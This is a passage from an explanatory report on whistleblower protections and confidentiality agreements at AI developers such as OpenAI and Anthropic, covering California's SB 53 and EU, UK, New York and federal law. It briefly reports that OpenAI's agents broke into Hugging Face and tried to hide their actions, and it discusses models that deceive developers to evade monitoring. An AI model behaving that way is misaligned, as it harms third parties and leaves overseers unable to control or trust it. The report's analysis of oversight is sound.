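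The journalist Kelsey Piper published the main terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. He called the clause one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him at OpenAI and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

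*Vox* then published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day demand, and Altman had signed company papers dated April 2023. Executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and was supporting one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His account still deserves some weight because he was at OpenAI during the events, but it does not settle what Altman knew.

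On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. A CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles adds that the company promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly refers to "a majority" of past employees.

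The release was also inconsistent and incomplete. OpenAI emailed some former employees that it was "releasing" them from the clause, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI could later change that intention, and the original contract could be amended only in writing signed by both sides. One person who had left years earlier was released from the clause but noticed that he was still barred from mentioning it, so he had to write back for permission.

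*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and only five of them had publicly reported being released by then. Its list of former employees included people working on AI policy and safety evaluation, among them Christiano, who was then at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Being on the list did not show that a person had signed, and several people on it replied that they had not. The possibility still matters for oversight, because an official or evaluator who has secretly promised not to criticise a company is badly placed to judge it.

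Beth Barnes of METR, one of the evaluators who had signed, replied that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements held back researchers' criticism more, because the most useful criticism usually depends on something a person saw at work. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. If she is right, OpenAI's reversal removed an indefensible clause but left the larger restrictions in place.

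### The complaint to the SEC

The exit agreement also raised a question of federal law. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to SEC staff, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

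Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024 and sent a letter to its chair on 1 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they also said OpenAI had required employees to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. In a large case, the SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, which can make up for a career ended by reporting. Employees who have waived the award can still report, but they have much less reason to take the risk.

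Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). A lawyer for the whistleblowers told the *Post* that the SEC had responded to them, but it was not clear whether the agency had opened an investigation (The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC is not known to have brought a case against OpenAI over the agreements.

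### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, but departing employees had less to lose. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied the terms to vested shares. It had routinely put them into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to see the practice as contrary to its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June, about two weeks after the *Vox* article.

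McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A reader objected that at least one agreement had been clear, because it forbade the employee to mention the clause. In a follow-up, McCandlish did not deny that confidential agreements had existed. He said Anthropic now allowed people to disclose them but would still honour its own obligations, for instance under mutual agreements. Permission to reveal a clause does not cancel it, but it allows outsiders to ask a former employee whether one exists and to consider the answer when interpreting that person's silence about the company.

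### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that staff are among the few people able to hold AI developers to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

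The letter set out four demands. The table compares them with the published commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement against criticism about risk, and no loss of vested shares for it | Mostly met by its promises of May 2024, except for mutual agreements | Mostly met by its statements of 2024, except for mutual agreements |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: an anonymous line run by the company, and freedom to contact regulators | Partly met: internal channels with confidentiality protections |
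| Freedom to raise risks with the public, if trade secrets stay protected | Partly met: leavers may give opinions, but not confidential information | Partly met for criticism, with no known permission to reveal confidential information |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks when other routes have failed | Not met, apart from a narrow exception under EU law | No known commitment |

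OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from 12 January, allows people to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. Its list of authorities includes Congress and California's attorney general, but not journalists or safety organisations. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The rule on channels is relevant to Korbak's use of Signal before his dismissal in October.

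The policy was written for people who work at OpenAI, and only its appendix for the European Union extends protection to former employees. Former employees elsewhere have to rely on the promises of May 2024 and the law. OpenAI (2026) states on the web page introducing the policy that its confidentiality agreements still forbid former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

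It is hard for an outsider to judge whether a company's anonymous line is "verifiably" anonymous. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify the line's users, but its compliance team reads the reports and decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found no way for a dissatisfied employee to appeal directly to that committee. It still rated the policy the most comprehensive in the industry.

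Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A month later it released a policy that covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the whistleblowing policy partial. The October 2024 version of the framework promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent former staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, so a departing employee would need to check whether the current text still includes that promise.

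AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, reports that xAI told the institute it had a policy but kept it private. Outsiders therefore cannot check these three companies' rules against the letter, which is a reason to doubt the rules but does not prove that they are worse.

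### Legal limits on confidentiality

Departing employees keep some rights regardless of what they have signed. Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC, but only those about possible breaches of securities law. A failed safety test is not such a breach, but it could become relevant if the company told investors that the model had passed. This possibility has mattered more for Anthropic since it listed on the stock market in November.

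The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers more kinds of wrongdoing. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It applies to former employees, and an employer cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from them under the Act if its confidentiality contracts don't mention the immunity.

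The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. It also protects only against trade-secret claims, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. Courts are reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities, but a former employee may have to go through a lawsuit to get that protection.

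California law limits exit agreements more directly. An employer may not use a separation agreement to stop a person from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the person reasonably believes to be illegal. An employer that offers such an agreement must generally tell the departing employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. The agreement may still protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve unlawful acts. California's SB 53 also restricts contracts that stop covered employees, who are responsible for handling the most serious risks, from reporting certain dangers to the authorities.

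### An example

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests whether a new model helps with making biological weapons, as her company's safety framework requires. The model fails the safety test, but the company releases it anyway and states in the published system card that it passed. She resigns and takes no documents. She signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement agreement.

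She can tell a lawyer almost everything. If she is considering a report about the false system card, the trade-secret immunity covers what she tells the lawyer in confidence. The statute's wording less clearly covers a conversation only about her own legal position, but lawyers must keep such conversations secret and a company would have little to gain by suing over one. Her position would be more difficult if she had taken documents. OpenAI's policy, for example, treats taking them outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it.

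Her legal position is also fairly strong if she goes to California's attorney general. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she has a suspected violation to report, and she can explain how the test worked as well as the result. Her position would be weaker if the system card had admitted the failure and the release had been legal, because she might then be reporting a serious danger but no offence. SB 53 protects some reports of that kind by employees, but it is unclear whether this covers someone who has already left. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* cites the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, who says that about 45 states, including California, allow for concerns that involve no breach of law. These rules mainly concern employers who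 punish staff, so they may not help against a claim that she broke a contract.

An external evaluator such as METR might understand the result better than any official, but it is neither a government official nor her lawyer, so she has no comparable right to share the result with it. Even if the evaluator has a confidentiality agreement with the company, that does not give her permission to speak. She could ask the company for permission, or describe the problem in general terms without naming the developer or the model. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders do this by anonymously putting questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. She could also suggest that the evaluator ask the company for its full biological test results, although the company might argue that even this hint drew on what she had learned at work.

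Going to the newspaper is her riskiest choice. Her confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers the test result, and neither Rule 21F-17 nor the trade-secret immunity protects a disclosure to a journalist. She might argue that the result is not a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes information that would help a competitor copy a system from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Reporting only that the model failed would embarrass the company but would hardly help a rival build anything, whereas the prompts that made it fail might be valuable and dangerous to publish. This argument could defeat a trade-secret claim, but not a claim that she broke her contract.

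A court might refuse to enforce the contract because it hid an unlawful deception from the public. Courts have little precedent for applying that principle to a safety test of an AI model, and the employee would be risking her own money. If she had worked in the EU, its whistleblower law might protect her for publicly disclosing a breach of EU law if the authorities had failed to act in time or the danger was imminent.

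She can fairly safely tell the newspaper that she resigned because she no longer trusts the company's safety testing, and she can criticise any flaw in the system card that a careful reader could find without her help. She should not say which test was misreported. That would leave readers to decide how far to trust her without the one fact that would persuade them, but the attorney general could ask the company for the records.

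## Which laws protect staff who report a danger?

A safety researcher who reports a danger while she still works for an AI developer risks losing her job and being sued. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by forbidding retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. But each law limits who is protected, what they can report and whom they can report it to, and an employee who misjudges one of these limits may have no protection.

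California's SB 53 is the most relevant law because part of it applies specifically to AI safety staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

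### Who may report under SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Both counts have probably grown since, because developers have trained bigger models and earned more.

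The Act gives its strongest protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies. A security engineer's position is less clear, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the safety team's specialists in catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, a security engineer can't be sure before reporting that she has this protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as too narrow.

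To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals either that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the developer has broken no law. She keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong, provided her belief was reasonable given what she knew.

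A risk counts as catastrophic only if the developer's model threatens to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an expected 49 deaths would fall short of the threshold, as would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size would also fall outside the definition if a criminal directed it with a model's help.

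Employees outside the safety team must rely mostly on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague able to investigate it. SB 53 made this law more useful by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must now follow its published safety framework, and frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A product engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company skipped a test its framework required, but not if she reports that the framework requires too few tests.

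### Where a report may go

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a developer from using any policy or contract to prevent such a report. The Act does not list journalists, nonprofits or external evaluators as recipients. It may also exclude members of Congress, because it does not define "federal authority".

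Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

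The quarterly rule is valuable because it gives directors information that managers might otherwise keep from them. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. If they had used such a channel to report a catastrophic danger, OpenAI would have had to share the warning with directors. But quarterly reports can arrive too late. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so a report made in May could have reached directors after the break-in and still met the deadline. The Act also refers only to the developer's own officers and directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation that controls the company, so the Act does not clearly entitle the committee's members to these reports unless they also sit on the company's board.

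An anonymous channel may not hide a reporter's identity for long, because only a handful of people could have written a detailed report about an unusual test. The Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the reporter. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

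### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a manager dismisses a researcher partly because she reported a danger and partly because she missed deadlines. She does not have to prove that the report was the main reason. The company would have to produce strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone, perhaps by showing that it had dismissed other people for similar delays. This division of the burden is reasonable because the company has the personnel records and she usually doesn't.

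A court can order temporary relief, such as keeping an employee in her job while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may also make the company pay her legal fees. SB 53's whistleblower section does not set out a right to damages, which is partly why Tech Policy Press expects expensive litigation over remedies. But the section's remedies add to those in other laws. The Institute for Law & AI and a law firm's guide for employers, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), both conclude that employees can claim damages.

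The Greenberg Traurig guide also mentions penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but these do not apply to retaliation. The attorney general can seek them when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. The general penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A lawsuit and the publicity around it are probably much stronger deterrents.

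### The company's duty to report incidents

SB 53 relies on developers as well as individual employees to report dangers. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

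For this purpose, an incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if the theft of model weights or a loss of control has caused death or injury. Even without harm, an incident qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

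It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, so the case would depend mainly on deception. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done during the summer's incidents. ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines one.

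The reporting deadline also depends on the date of discovery. OpenAI's investigators linked the company's agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, which would put a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Some staff had known about the agents' message board since late May. If the message board alone had qualified as an incident, and their knowledge counted as the company's, the deadline would have passed in June. A company can report only what somebody has noticed and recognised as serious, so meeting the duty depends on the experienced staff whose departures cause concern.

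### The same danger reported to three recipients

Suppose a safety employee in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model sometimes breaks into other computer systems on its own while working on unrelated tasks. She has reasonable cause to think that, after release, it could shut down a power grid and kill hundreds of people. The company has followed its safety framework and described the test results honestly, but decides to release the model anyway.

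SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to her manager. The company may not punish her for the report, even if the manager disagrees and the company has broken no law, but it may still release the model. A product engineer who made the same report would probably have no protection, because she is not a covered employee and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies only when the employee suspects a breach of law.

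SB 53 also protects a safety employee who goes to the attorney general, even if she has not told the company first. The attorney general may pass her report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or state agencies, but it is less clear what any of them could do. The Institute for Law & AI says that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

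SB 53 would not protect her if she reported to an outside nonprofit. The company could dismiss her for breaching confidentiality and might sue her. The nonprofit could write to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but in this example no such incident has happened yet. The office may review incident reports from the public but is required to review only those from developers.

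The order of her reports could also matter. If she told her manager on Monday and the nonprofit on Wednesday, and the company dismissed her on Friday, she could argue that Monday's report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for Wednesday's disclosure alone. Telling her manager first improves her legal position but does not permit her to tell the nonprofit.

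### Facts like those of the October dismissals

House Democrats called the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October "apparent whistleblowers", according to Constantin. They may be whistleblowers in the everyday sense, but SB 53 would protect them only if they had made a qualifying report to a qualifying recipient. All three worked on safety, so they have a good case for being covered employees.

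Their contacts with outside researchers are the weakest basis for a claim. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him at his dismissal that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Even if that was the whole reason, SB 53 does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients of protected reports. A claim based on the researchers' public posts would face the same problem. Their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies cannot have caused the dismissals because it came a week later.

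Their internal conversations are more likely to be protected. Balesni says he discussed monitorability with an executive and a board member, and Korbak says he complained to colleagues about METR's access. A court would need to ask whether those colleagues had the necessary authority, and whether either man was reporting a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. A proposal that companies should avoid certain designs may be too general to count. Korbak's complaint might qualify if he reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking a commitment in its published framework or misleading people about its risks. Wang says she made a report about an executive's email, but it did not concern a danger from a model.

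If one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had made a protected report that contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway for mishandling information. It might cite its claim, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Too little is public to say which side would have the better case.

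### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. This works fairly well in an industry with detailed safety rules. A worker at a chemical plant who sees a leaking valve can probably name a regulation that the plant is breaking. An AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often has no such rule to cite, because few laws specify when a developer must hold a model back.

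SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting covered employees who report catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. But it would not clearly help an employee worried about monitorability. If a developer adopts a design that hides more of its models' reasoning, an employee could reasonably consider the design reckless but struggle to show a "specific and substantial danger", because no particular disaster may be foreseeable.

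Making more safety promises legally binding also helps, because any employee can then report a broken promise as a violation, but it gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, skipping an outside review is a reportable violation if the company wrote in its framework that experts "will" review a model, but not if it wrote that they "may". OpenAI's recent safety documents use the weaker kind of wording in several places, perhaps for flexibility, and each instance reduces what staff can safely report.

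### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state puts into national law. It has automatically covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before then, an employee might have had protection if the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety, privacy or information security (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The Commission's AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

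The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. Contractors, former staff, shareholders, non-executive directors and people who work for suppliers can qualify if they learned of the breach through their work. It also forbids retaliation against relatives who work in the same field, such as a spouse at the same company. A similar rule would be useful in San Francisco, where both partners in many couples work in AI.

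A staff member who reports a danger must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can go to the company or to the authorities first. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had justified reasons for its actions. In California, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the punishment before the employer had to prove this.

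The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules, so in principle it does not protect staff who report a danger that involves neither. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which means that failing to control a serious danger may itself be a breach.

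Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People with a professional connection to a developer can also report anonymously to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The office has committed to acknowledging reports within seven working days, saying within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

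A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but EU law is unlikely to stop a Californian employer from dismissing her for it. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, compares the AI Office to American regulators, which accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

### The United Kingdom

British law is especially relevant to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Danger to any individual's health or safety counts, even if nobody has broken a law, and the Act has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people.

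A worker may report to the employer or, under slightly stricter conditions, to a regulator on an official list. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so she must find a listed body whose responsibilities cover the danger. The Act can also protect a disclosure to a journalist or a nonprofit. For this protection, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must generally have tried another route first or have good reason to fear using it. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. These conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

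A contract cannot prevent a disclosure that meets these conditions. Dismissal for making one is automatically unfair, and compensation has no upper limit. An employee who applies to a tribunal within seven days of losing her job can sometimes get an order continuing her pay until the full hearing. An external evaluator would usually have less protection, because the law mainly concerns a person's relationship with her own employer.

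### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarizes the final version. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. As in California, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but individuals cannot sue under the Act.

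New York's original RAISE Act bill protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those provisions before it became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law still protects staff in New York, including former employees and individual independent contractors, according to the text reproduced in the Greater Rochester Chamber's *NYS Whistleblower Protection Act*. Since 2022 it has protected people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no law has been broken (Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*).

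Under New York's section 740, an employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, but should normally try to alert the employer before contacting a public body. The section does not protect disclosures to a nonprofit or a newspaper. Even so, an ordinary engineer in New York has better protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than one in California, although only California's AI law has a whistleblower section.

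### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies across the United States. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee (U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)).

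Under the bill, people could report breaches of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would cover dangers that break no law, and it would not require more than 50 deaths. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss among the permitted recipients. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay.

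The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), though it has considerable support. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair to back it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is not clear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

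Congress could also weaken the existing protections. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the whistleblower bill in the House, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. The office of Lori Trahan, the act's co-author, said the act would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but its whistleblower section could survive, depending on the act's final wording.

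### Protection by role

The table applies to people who report to a permitted recipient and whose work falls under the law in question. The California column combines SB 53 with section 1102.5, and the New York column covers section 740.

| Person | California | EU directive | UK | New York | Federal bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Yes, for illegality and catastrophic dangers | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, for illegality and dangers to health or safety | Yes, for illegality and specific public dangers | Yes |
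| Other employee | For illegality only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Yes | Often, depending on the working arrangement | Yes, if an individual who employs nobody | Yes |
| Former employee | Can sue over a past dismissal, but protection for later reports is unclear | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Director | Only if also an employee | Yes | Usually only if also a worker | Probably only if also an employee | Probably only if also an employee |
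| External evaluator | No | Usually, if the information came through work | Usually not against the developer | Only if an individual contractor of the developer | Unclear, unless an individual contractor |

California's SB 53 excludes contractors and evaluators from its protections. This is a serious weakness because developers often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous behaviour. Some contractors know more about a model's failures than most of the company's own staff. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

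### The employers' objection

Employers worry that broad protection will encourage mistaken or dishonest reports. Before New York expanded section 740, The Business Council of New York State opposed a bill to protect employees who reasonably but wrongly believed that their employer had broken the law. It called reasonable belief a "fuzzy, unclear standard" and feared that companies would face a lawsuit whenever an employee wanted one. An AI developer could also argue that reports may expose valuable secrets, and that an employee who expects to be fired might report a danger first to make firing her harder.

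SB 53 already limits who can receive a report, which is a sensible response to the objection about secrets. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government. But the objection is a poor reason to exclude contractors, who already know the secrets and would send their reports to the same officials as employees.

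Protecting only employees who turn out to be right would deter many honest people from reporting. An employee may see one failed test without knowing whether another team has fixed the problem, and she cannot settle the legal question before she speaks. Requiring reasonable cause filters out invented reports, and SB 53 allows a company to discipline someone for unrelated conduct. The employers are right that the burden of proof will sometimes make a justified dismissal hard to defend, especially if managers kept poor records. But a company can reduce that risk by recording its reasons and treating similar cases alike, while an employee can do much less to protect herself from a manager who hides why he dismissed her.

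The restrictions in SB 53 also have a drawback, because limiting reports to officials makes sense only if the officials can understand a technical warning and act on it. The Institute for Law & AI recommends giving both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services access to specialist expertise. Without it, the law might keep secrets safe but leave reported dangers unaddressed.

### Cases, figures and surveys

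There is little evidence yet that these protections work for AI staff. No court is known to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53, and none of the three researchers dismissed in October is known to have brought one. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November was not an employee's retaliation claim.

California has no official figures on employee reports yet. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. New York's first report on incidents is due in January 2028. A low number of employee reports could mean that there were few dangers, that staff did not know about the reporting channel or that they were afraid to use it.

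A survey could help to distinguish these explanations, but there seems to be no public, representative survey of whether AI developers' staff know about or trust the channels. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written notice every year that each employee acknowledges. A signed acknowledgement shows that an employee received the notice. Researchers would learn more by describing a plausible danger to safety staff, engineers and contractors and asking whom they would tell, whether they think the law would protect them and whether they would expect to keep their jobs.

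## What happens to oversight when board members leave?

A warning from safety staff is of little use unless somebody can overrule the managers, and inside an AI developer that is mainly the board's job. Boards act by voting, so when a director leaves, the number of votes needed for a decision may change, and whoever chooses the successor gains influence.

### How an empty seat changes a vote

Suppose a board decides by simple majority and every director votes. A board of nine needs five votes to dismiss a chief executive. If an opponent of the dismissal leaves, the remaining eight directors still need five votes, so the departure doesn't help the supporters. If a second opponent leaves, the remaining seven need only four. If a supporter leaves instead, the remaining supporters are no closer to a majority and may be one vote further away.

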